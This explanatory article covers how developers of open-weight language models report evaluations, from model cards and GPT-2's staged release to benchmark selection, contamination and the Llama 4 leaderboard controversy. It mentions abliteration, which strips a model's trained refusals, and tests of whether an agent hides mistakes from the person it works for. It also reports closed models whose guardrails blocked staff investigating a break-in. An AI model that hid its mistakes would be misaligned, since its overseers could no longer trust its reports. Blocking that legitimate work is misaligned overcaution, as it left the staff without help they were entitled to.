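# Evaluation reporting in open-weight language model releases: from marketing claims to responsible-release disclosure

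## What does a developer publish when it releases an open-weight model?

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all released such models. Along with the parameters, a developer usually publishes some account of how it tested the model, which may include benchmark scores (results on standard sets of questions or tasks), safety test results, or both. Publishing these results is called evaluation reporting. It matters especially for open models because the developer cannot take a model back once it is released, and the people who build on it may know little else about how it behaves.

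### Weights, source code and hosted access

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, over many examples, until the network predicts text well. To produce an answer, a computer combines the user's text with the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, and repeats. Someone who has the weights, the code for the network's design and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, therefore has the whole model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines an open-weight model as one whose developer supplies the complete weights and tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute those probabilities for any input.

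Models vary widely in size, even within one family, and a developer may release the weights of only some of them. Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December 2026. It has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report on the launch by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the memory requirement in its headline as 18 gigabytes, which is within reach of a good home computer. The largest model in the family, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba had not released its weights when the smaller model came out.

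"Open-source" is a looser term. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reserves it for models whose source code is public, and notes that some models are both. Stricter definitions also require the training code and information about the training data. Companies use the term more freely. Alibaba Cloud's launch post for a model called Qwen3.6-27B describes an earlier Qwen model as the company's "open-source flagship", though the post invites readers to download weights. An outsider who has only the weights can test what a model does, but may also need the training data to find out why the model does it or whether the test questions were already in that data.

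The other main way to use a model is hosted access, where the model runs on a company's computers and is reached through a website or an API (an interface for software). Michaelov and colleagues point out that the user then deals with a whole system, of which the language model is only one part. The company may add hidden instructions, web search, and filters on inputs and outputs. It can also change any of these without notice, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same. On one test of whether a number is prime, scores moved by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test can no longer be repeated on those GPT-3.5 versions because OpenAI has withdrawn them.

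Developers often offer the same model in several ways. Alibaba Cloud offered Qwen3.6-27B through a chat site and as downloadable weights, and planned to add an API. Someone who downloads the weights would learn little from a safety result that the company obtained on the chat site with its filters running.

### Why a release cannot be undone

A company that hosts its model can respond to misuse. According to CBS News, Anthropic said it banned and reported accounts that had misused its Claude models, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of a downloaded model has no accounts to close and usually can't see what people do with their copies. It can delete the official download page or publish a corrected version, but neither step affects copies people have already downloaded. People also share their copies. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B under the Apache 2.0 licence,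 which lets anyone modify the model, use it commercially and pass it on.

People can also change the model's behaviour. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a company's safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once the weights are public. That is about right for the filters and monitoring that a host runs on its own servers, which are not included with the weights. It is less accurate for the refusals that a developer trains into the model, which come with the download and remain unless someone deliberately removes them. Removing them is called abliteration, and it makes a model stop refusing requests, good and bad alike. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 results. Many are probably variants of the same few popular models, so the figure is better evidence of how easy the technique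 is than of how many separate models people have altered.

### The documents

Six kinds of document can accompany a release. The division of labour below is typical, though on small teams the same few people may write everything.

| Document | Who writes it | For whom | Usual contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Research and marketing staff | Customers, programmers, journalists | Main claims, a benchmark table with rivals' scores, links to the model |
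| Technical report | The research team | Other researchers | Architecture, training method, fuller results and test settings |
| Model card | The team that prepares the release | People about to run the model or build on it | Uses, test results, limits, running instructions |
| System card | Safety and evaluation staff | Outside researchers, officials, the press | Safety tests, their results, and the safeguards in place |
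| Licence | Lawyers | Anyone who downloads the model | Rights to use, change and redistribute it, with any conditions |
| Acceptable-use policy | Lawyers and policy staff | Users and downstream developers | Forbidden uses, such as fraud or weapons work |

Downstream developers, in the last row, are people or firms that build on a model someone else released. They usually work from the model card, a format that dates from 2019, because it is on the download page. Someone other than the model's developer may write the card. NVIDIA, for example, wrote its own card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which it lists in its model catalogue. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* states that the model is ready for commercial use and that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it, and it refers readers to Qwen's card.

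The documents also overlap in other ways. Launch posts and model cards often share benchmark tables. System cards deal mainly with safety but also contain technical detail useful to competitors. For example, Qwen corrected faulty test items for one of its benchmarks using fixes that Anthropic had proposed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

Licences differ in how much they restrict use. Apache 2.0, a general software licence, contains no list of forbidden uses, while Meta attached an acceptable-use policy to its Llama models. Such a policy gives the developer legal grounds for complaint against a user who breaks it, but it does not prevent misuse, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model will seldom learn of a breach.

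### Four terms for tests

A capability evaluation measures how well a model does a task. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the model has to repair real faults in existing software, and its score is the percentage it repairs. Almost every number in a launch post comes from a capability evaluation.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully or could help someone do serious harm. A tester might ask the model for the synthesis route to a nerve agent and have a chemist judge whether the answer would actually help someone make it. Other safety evaluations test the model's own conduct, such as whether it hides a mistake from the person it works for when acting as an agent.

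The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. If a tester sends 200 requests for help with crimes and the model declines 180, the rate is 90%. The figure depends heavily on which requests the tester picked, and a model that refuses many requests may also refuse legitimate ones. For example, CBS News reports that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company's staff tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the models' guardrails blocked the work because it looked like an attack. The staff used open-weight models instead.

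A worst-case evaluation measures the most dangerous performance a model can reach after someone removes its safeguards or trains it further for harm. Testers might strip the refusals from a copy of the model, train it on virology texts, and then measure how much it helps with growing a dangerous pathogen. For open weights, this is closer to what a determined misuser would have than a refusal rate is, because a refusal rate describes only the model as released.

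DeepSeek has moved part of the way towards such testing. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company's new safety framework, its published rules on which risks to test for and how to respond, assesses downloadable models separately from its website and API. DeepSeek must test candidates for open release without service-level safeguards such as its filters. A full worst-case evaluation would also try to bypass the refusals trained into the model.

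### One release, sorted

Most people first hear of a new open model through its launch scores. 智东西 counted 12 benchmarks published at the launch of Qwen4-35B-A3B. The model beat Inkling 2 Mini, a non-Chinese model of similar size, on 11 of them and tied on the twelfth. It also beat Alibaba's previous-generation Qwen3.8-27B on 10 and the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 6. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm independent of Alibaba, published a third-party evaluation almost immediately. It gave the model 25 points on its Intelligence Index, five more than Inkling 2 Mini or Qwen3.8-27B. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), which draws on the model card, covers the architecture, the kinds of task Alibaba emphasised in training, the licence and the compatible software. It includes no safety results, but it is only three paragraphs long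 and may have left out things that the card contains.

A model card contains more information than a news item. Qwen's card for Qwen3.5-4B is a typical example. This small model has 4 billion parameters and belongs to a series that Alibaba launched on February 16, 2026, according to LatestLY's *What Is Qwen 3.5?*.

Most of its results are capability scores. Two tables hold 70 rows, 26 for language and 44 for images and video, covering tasks from graduate-level science questions to reading charts and operating a phone. Qwen compares the model with several rivals and reports its losses as well as its wins. It beats GPT-5 Nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, on 35 of the 36 image and video tests for which both have a score. Against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with five times as many parameters, Qwen3.5-4B leads on 14 of 22 language tests but trails badly on coding, with 55.8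 against 74.6 on LiveCodeBench.

Short notes under the tables explain some of the settings. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, Qwen ran its own model with one fixed prompt and reported each rival's better score from two runs with different prompts, which, if anything, favours the rivals. Each result is a single figure with no margin of error.

These tables contain no safety results. None of the 70 rows gives a refusal rate, a result from a test of help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a score for the model with its safeguards removed. The closest is HallusionBench, which measures accuracy by checking whether a model misreads images. Alibaba may have run safety tests and published the results in another document or kept them private. Researchers who survey model cards face the same ambiguity.

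The limits stated in the card's running instructions are technical. The model handles 262,144 tokens of text at a time, or about a million with an extra setting. Qwen advises against going below 128,000 tokens because the model's reasoning suffers, and it recommends different settings for coding and for general use. These instructions help an engineer run the model well, but they are less useful for learning which jobs it is unfit for, beyond what the weaker scores suggest.

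Terms of use normally take up a line or two. Qwen's page for Qwen4-35B-A3B has the tag "apache-2.0". On the card for a related model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, Qwen also describes the intended use. This is a base model, meaning it has been through only the first stage of training, and Qwen intends it for further training and research, "not direct interaction", though the licence does not enforce that advice.

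A benchmark table like Qwen's works as an advertisement because the developer chooses the tests, the competitors and the order of the columns. Qwen4-35B-A3B, for example, wins 11 of 12 tests against one competitor and 6 against another. The table is also evidence, because each figure is a specific claim that others can check. Open weights make the check unusually direct, since anyone with enough computing power can download the model that Alibaba says it tested and rerun the benchmark.

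## How did open release change what developers were expected to say?

In 2018 a developer releasing a machine learning model had no standard format for reporting how well it worked. Over the next six years researchers came to expect test results and their limitations, a list of unsuitable uses and, for language models, some evidence about misuse. Some developers supplied all of this, but by the end of 2024 a company could also launch a successful open model with little more than a score table and a download link.

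### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. Its two examples were classifiers, which sort images or text into categories. People were using such systems in policing, hiring and medicine without knowing where they failed. For example, commercial face recognition systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, which came to light only after the researcher Joy Buolamwini found that they could not detect her face.

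The card's nine sections cover topics such as intended and unsuitable uses, the reasons for choosing each measure, the test data and the training data. Above all, Mitchell and colleagues wanted results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type, with a confidence interval for each figure. Their sample card for a smile detector shows that its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single overall score would have hidden.

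The model card proposal left developers in charge of their own cards. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card is only as accurate as its creators are honest, and they doubted that standardisation would soon prevent misleading cards. They also recommended outside audits. Developers adopted the format more readily than the statistics the proposal called for. Qwen's card for Qwen3.5-4B, for example, omits confidence intervals.

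A classifier does one job, so its developer can list the ways it might go wrong. A model that writes text on any subject is harder to document, because its developer cannot foresee most of its uses. OpenAI ran into this problem a few months later.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, on February 14, 2019. Much of the announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, was an ordinary research launch. A table listed ten results, each better than the previous record. OpenAI explained that the table included only GPT-2's record scores and that the model still fell short of specialised systems at tasks such as translation and summarisation.

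OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam, so it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. At first it published only the smallest of four versions. It planned to publish the larger versions in steps and study the effects in between, an approach it named "staged release" in May. Four universities and research centres studied the larger versions before the public could download them.

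| Date in 2019 | Version released | New evidence about the models |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Benchmark records for the full model, sample texts, known failures |
| May | 355 million | About 250,000 sample outputs per model and setting, and a first analysis of how easily software could detect them |
| August | 774 million | A survey of readers, and detection accuracy in the low to mid-90s |
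| November | 1.5 billion | Credibility scores by model size, a test of extremist use, a detector with about 95% accuracy, bias probes and a model card |

In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell University survey in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it reported another Cornell survey, in which readers rated the full model's credibility at 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version's at 6.72, and said that this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. The two surveys don't conflict, but OpenAI had gone from comparing GPT-2 with genuine news to comparing it with a model that anyone could already download. It is reasonable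 to ask how much a release adds, but a developer that releases in small steps can make almost any single step look minor.

The most demanding test came from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, where researchers trained GPT-2 further on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for them. This was an early worst-case evaluation, although nobody used the term. OpenAI published the finding and released the full model anyway, partly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that they had monitored online forums and found people who talked about misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical skill. They acknowledged that this method would probably miss states and sophisticated criminal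 groups.

### Was the caution itself publicity?

Many machine learning researchers believed OpenAI had held back the large GPT-2 model to generate media hype. Howard (2019) reported the complaint in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, a day after the announcement. OpenAI's handling of the press gave the critics some support. According to The Next Web, it had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so a wave of stories appeared on the same day. Matt Gardner, one of the critics, wrote on Twitter that journalists had seen the results early, while no researcher Gardner knew had seen the large model. Headlines then described an AI too dangerous to release, although OpenAI had said only that it was unsure.

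Critics also doubted that withholding the model achieved much. Howard estimated that another group could train an equivalent for about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding GPT-2 would give the public a couple of months to prepare, and would keep the model from small organisations but not from a government running a disinformation campaign. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had rebuilt the model, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

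The complaint that OpenAI wanted publicity fits its announcement better than its conduct over the following nine months. A company that wanted only headlines had little reason to negotiate legal agreements with four research partners, or to publish evidence that extremists could retrain its model. But OpenAI's warning about misuse was also a claim about the model's capability, and outsiders could check neither while OpenAI withheld the weights. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted this objection in its review of the year, but also noted that people who worked on AI policy had mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision.

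Other developers copied parts of the approach. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Grover, a model that wrote fake news, in stages, and Salesforce published an analysis of social effects with its model CTRL. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had worked with OpenAI on publication norms, later issued general advice for researchers in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which cites the staged release of GPT-2 as one of the pilots that showed growing interest in such norms.

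### Long papers: OPT and BLOOM

By 2022 the largest language models were mostly available only through paid APIs. In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold such access, jointly published a short set of practices for deploying language models. They advised developers to write and enforce usage rules, evaluate models comprehensively, document known weaknesses such as bias or insecure code, and share what they learned about misuse. The enforcement measures, such as rate limits, content filters and monitoring, require the developer to control the service, so only the advice on testing, documentation and sharing lessons applies to an open release.

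Meta released its OPT models in May 2022 in an attempt to match OpenAI's GPT-3 and let researchers study a model of that size. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, while OPT-175B went only to researchers who asked for it, under a non-commercial licence. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) cited the Partnership on AI's recommendations when explaining why they were disclosing so much.

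Zhang and colleagues published several unflattering results for OPT-175B. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, it scored 69.5 and GPT-3 scored 67.2, where a higher score means more bias. OPT did worse in seven of the nine categories. It also produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. The researchers suspected that unmoderated Reddit discussions in its training data were the cause. OPT beat GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, but they pointed out that the comparison might be unfair because OpenAI's API may have added safety controls to the original model.

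Zhang and colleagues were similarly suspicious of their good results. OPT-175B did surprisingly well on ConvAI2, a set of test conversations, so they checked whether the conversations had been in its training data. They searched the data for the first conversation in the set, found no match, and then got similar scores on a hidden, unpublished version. They also released the logbook of a training run in which hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Overall, they concluded that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment".

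That summer BigScience released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. BigScience was an open collaboration that grew out of Hugging Face and the French research community and registered more than 1,200 participants. It published a detailed model card and made the weights available to anyone who accepted its licence. The lawyers and researchers who wrote the licence based its 13 use restrictions partly on the uses and limits described in the card, whereas in most releases the two documents have little to do with each other.

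BigScience also chose to report typical performance rather than the best it could get. *BLOOM* (2022) explains that the researchers wrote their test prompts in advance and did not refine them by trying them on models, because a new user would not have the benefit of that tuning. On several tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, the average scores of both BLOOM and OPT across prompts were close to chance, a result few launch tables would include. However, readers cannot easily compare scores measured this way with a competitor's best-case figures.

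Both groups could be this candid because neither was selling its model and their readers were researchers, who value a careful account of a model's failures for the problems it gives them to work on.

### LLaMA, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of the GPT-2 report, had moved to Hugging Face by early 2023. Her paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) replaces the choice between open and closed with six positions: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable weights, and fully open, with the training data and code public too. More open releases let more outsiders study the model but give the developer less control over its use. The paper also notes that a middle position can be hard to hold. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after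 12 days.

In February 2023, a few weeks after Solaiman's paper appeared, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, who described the models in *LLaMA* (2023), followed the pattern of OPT. They listed the training datasets, tested for bias, toxicity and false statements, and found that the larger models produced more toxic text. In the model card, they warned against using LLaMA in applications without further work on its risks. Approved researchers might have heeded that warning, but after the leak it was the only safety guidance for a much larger group that Meta had never vetted.

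When Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023, it disclosed far more about safety than it had for LLaMA, but less about how it made the model. The Llama 2 paper, more than 70 pages long, reported that over 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, had tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and that human raters had judged the models' answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time for enough of this adversarial testing. But the paper described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available sources, whereas the LLaMA paper had listed each dataset and its share.

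Two months later the French start-up Mistral AI released Mistral 7B by posting a download link on Twitter. Its launch post compared the model with Llama 2 13B, which has nearly twice as many parameters, and reported that Mistral 7B beat it on every benchmark shown. The company said the chat version had no moderation mechanisms. In a nine-page paper that October, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues reported that the chat model refused all 175 unsafe prompts they tried when they gave it a recommended safety instruction. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave that instruction out, so the result applies only when it is included.

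Mistral AI had given its main audience the information it needed. Programmers choosing a small model want to know whether it is better than their current one, whether it will run on their hardware and whether the licence permits commercial use. They could find this out from the score table, the parameter count and the Apache 2.0 licence. They may later need to know how the model treats distressed or malicious customers, but they rarely choose a model on that basis.

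### Faster releases and public rankings

In 2023, some developers treated an open release as a research publication and explained at length how they had built and tested the model, while others treated it as a product launch. Meta did both for Llama 2, but its pace of releases made this harder to keep up. It released two generations of Llama in 2023, then four sets of models in 2024, in April, July, September and December.

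Developers began to publish papers after releasing their models. Meta launched Llama 3 in April 2024 with a blog post and a model card, and published the full paper in July. Meta still reported in detail. The paper was longer than Llama 2's and included tests of whether the models helped people with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. But by then people had been downloading and building on Llama 3 for three months. Mistral AI likewise posted a download link for its next model, Mixtral 8x7B, in December 2023 and the paper in January. Released weights can't be recalled, so a safety result published three months later cannot affect the decision to release or the choices of early users.

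The number of open projects was also growing quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a count by GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which found nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than the year before. Users needed a quick way to compare so many options, and Hugging Face had launched one in May 2023, the Open LLM Leaderboard. It ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks, covering subjects such as school science, common sense and arithmetic. One, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, but none tests whether it will help with a crime. By June 2024, when the first edition closed, 7,173 models had complete results, an average of more than 500 a month.

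In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined how this competition related to disclosure. Of 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024, 15.9% had any evaluation in their documentation and 2.2% described risks or limitations. Individuals had uploaded about 88% of these models, so the low figures reflect hobbyists' practices more than those of companies like Meta. In a smaller group of 7,092 models with fuller records, models whose cards reported an evaluation had about two and a half times the odds of also documenting risks, compared with models whose cards did not.

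Among models competing on the leaderboard, though, higher scores were associated with less disclosure. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 789 entrants and controlled for factors such as model size, team size and popularity. An increase of one standard deviation in a model's average score was associated with 53% lower odds that its developer had documented risks. Companies were also less likely than other developers to document risks. These results don't establish that the ranking discouraged disclosure, because developers who care most about scores may care less about documentation. The estimate also depends on a small number of cases, since fewer than 70 of the 789 models described any risks. The sample excludes models whose developers kept their training data private, including most of the famous ones. Even so, one would expect this result if a leaderboard rewards the score and ignores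 the rest of the model card.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate positive effect on downloads. But a detailed card takes far longer to write than a score table, and it may draw attention to faults that competitors leave out of their own cards.

By January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and brought open weights to a much wider public, researchers had a good idea of what a careful release should contain, and OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2 had each shown a version of it. But no common standard required developers to include it. Özcan and colleagues still found no such standard that July, a few months after Meta released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The practices described here date from 2019 to 2024, and several of the developers involved have since changed what they publish.

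## How far can launch benchmark scores be trusted?

Developers usually publish benchmark scores for an open model even when they disclose little else about it. Most of these scores are probably accurate, in the sense that someone ran the test and got that result. But accurate scores can still mislead, depending on how the developer ran the tests and which results it published.

Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful recent example because Moonshot published long notes on its methods and outsiders tested the model within days. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), appeared on July 16 and listed 35 results for K3 beside those of five rivals. The three rivals that matter most here are Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. Moonshot promised to release the weights by July 27, so at first outsiders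 could test K3 only through the company's own service.

### Choosing the tests

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the tests measured vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Moonshot included no tests of long documents, advanced mathematics, or skills relevant to biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

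These omissions could change the result. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 tests and lost on 14, so six more losses in advanced mathematics would have reversed the tally. Three of the 19 wins were by 0.2 points or less, and Moonshot gave no margins of error. A developer may choose its tests innocently, since it will tend to test the skills it worked hardest on, but the count of wins then partly reflects what it was trying to build.

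### Settings and borrowed scores

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and most such models have an effort setting that controls how long they spend on this. Moonshot ran K3 at "max", its highest setting and the only one available at launch, and ran most rivals at their highest settings too. The scores therefore described what early users were getting, but they did not show how well K3 would do in the cheaper modes that Moonshot planned to add.

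Coding and agentic scores also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model open files, run programs and retry after a mistake. Moonshot used its own harness for some of K3's tests and Anthropic's or OpenAI's for others. In two cases where it tried K3 with a second harness, the choice made little difference. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, with Moonshot's harness and 67.3 with a generic one. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, K3 did slightly better with Anthropic's harness, and Moonshot reported the lower score in its table. A single setting mattered more on BrowseComp, a web research test. K3 scored 91.2 when the software condensed earlier notes to save space, which put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and 90.4 when it did not, which tied the two models.

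Running five rivals on 35 tests is expensive, so Moonshot copied many of their scores from other companies' posts and public leaderboards, which can introduce errors and unfair comparisons. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the launch post listed K3 at 88.3 and both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 at 84.6. Moonshot AI's later *Kimi K3* model card lists Fable 5 at 88.0, which cuts K3's lead over it from 3.7 points to 0.3. Moonshot credited the testing firm Artificial Analysis for Fable 5's score both times. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* page reports a score of 85.0 from the firm's own test of K3. If the firm ran both models the same way, K3 trails Fable 5 by three points on this test.

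Some of K3's own scores also changed. Its score on Toolathlon, a test of using many software tools together, rose from 73.2 in the launch post to 76.5 in the card. Its rivals' scores stayed the same, so K3 moved from fifth place to second. Moonshot's notes do not explain the change.

Hardware and safeguards can distort a comparison too. Moonshot ran PostTrainBench on Nvidia H20 chips but took three rivals' scores from the official results, which use the faster H100. On SWE-Marathon, a set of long coding jobs, K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35. But when Fable 5 refuses a request that looks dangerous, the software passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moonshot disclosed in the model card that this happened on 35% of the tasks and might have lowered Fable 5's score.

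Refusals may also explain much of the gap between K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Moonshot's in-house coding test, which includes some cybersecurity tasks. K3 scored 72.9 and Sol 64.8, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked Sol on 10 of the 80 tasks. If those ten counted as zero, Sol averaged about 74 on the other 70. Refusing less raises a model's score in a capability table like this one, and a reader interested in safety could easily mistake the lower score for a lack of skill.

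The scoring rule can matter more than any of these settings. In the model card, K3 scores 94.6% on Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal tasks, while Artificial Analysis gives it 5.3% on a later version of the same test. Moonshot reported the share of marking criteria that K3 met. Artificial Analysis reported the share of tasks on which K3 met every criterion and passed a check for invented facts. These results are compatible, because a model that meets each criterion 94.6% of the time would meet all of them on only about 6% of tasks with 50 independent criteria. A lawyer who has to correct any mistake before filing a document would care more about the lower number.

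### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text that comes largely from the web, where many benchmark questions and their answers are available. A model that has seen a question in training may remember the answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a benchmark by working them out, and has memorised the answers to a random 20% of the benchmark. It will score about 68%, because it gets the memorised 20% right and solves 60% of the rest, but it would score about 60% on new problems of similar difficulty.

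A developer can check whether test questions leaked into its training data by searching for them, as Meta did for one test of its OPT model, although a search for exact copies will miss translations and paraphrases. Outsiders can seldom do this because most developers keep their training data private. Their best alternative is a test whose questions are unpublished, such as Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office documents from thousands of files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) placed K3 second on this test, behind Fable 5. Memorised answers could not explain that result, although a columnist at the news site Semafor dismissed the benchmarks behind K3's reputation as take-home tests on which it is fairly easy to cheat.

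### The best of ten

A developer finishing a model often has several candidate versions. Suppose it has ten equally good ones and measures each on a leaderboard where scores have a standard error of 10 points, meaning that about two-thirds of measurements fall within 10 points of the true score. Each version has about a 16% chance of scoring at least 10 points too high. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%.

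The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best of the ten versions will score about 15 points too high. The average excess is about 6 points with two versions and about 20 with 27. Even if the developer reports the winning score honestly, it will still be inflated, and a reader who sees only that score cannot tell.

In practice, candidate versions differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer also tends to select a better model. If the true differences between versions are as widely spread as the measurement errors, about half of the winner's apparent advantage will be real. Retesting the winner on new data would show how much of its advantage is real.

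### Llama 4

On April 5, 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, enough for second place. LMArena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and now Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. The advertised score came from what Meta called an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which Meta did not release.

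People who downloaded Maverick noticed that it behaved differently from the version on LMArena's leaderboard. That experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoji, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) from the technology news site The Decoder. It fell from second to fifth under LMArena's style control option, which adjusts the ratings for length and formatting. LMArena then tested the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd on April 12. The Decoder cautioned that neighbouring models often differed only marginally, so a fall of 30 places may overstate the difference in quality.

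LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and changed its rules. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this model was customised to optimise for human preference. Meta told the press that it experiments with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out in Meta's defence that LMArena had not forbidden customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not say in the name or the launch post that the downloadable version might do much worse. Interconnects' newsletter article *Llama 4* called it a major slight to Meta's community that the company had not released the model behind its main result.

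Some people also suspected that Meta had trained on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this and blamed the uneven results on companies that had not yet set up the new models properly. Faulty hosting is a problem for open models because anyone may run them. Artificial Analysis later began to measure how much accuracy each host loses. But faulty hosting can't explain a leaderboard score that came from a different version. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

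Outside testers have also made mistakes that set scores too low. Artificial Analysis at first marked some of the Llama 4 models' multiple-choice answers wrong because of their format. When it began to accept answers such as "The best answer is A", Llama 4 Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Meta had also tested many versions on LMArena before the launch. LMArena allowed developers to test privately and make only one version public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 head-to-head comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private versions from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google, but none from a university.

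Singh and colleagues then tried the practice themselves. Many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Singh and colleagues also argued that the leaderboard favoured closed models in other ways. OpenAI and Google received about 20% and 19% of all LMArena data, against roughly 30% for 83 open-weight models combined. LMArena also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, mostly without announcing it, and 64% of those dropped without notice were open. LMArena data is valuable because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of one model's training mix from zero to 70%, the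 model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from LMArena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

Arena disputed much of this. It said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It also said that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI judge, so gains there don't prove gains on the live site. By Arena's count, open models took part in 40.9% of the comparisons, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. These figures differ mostly because the paper's low figure covers only models whose data and code are also public. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to about 39%.

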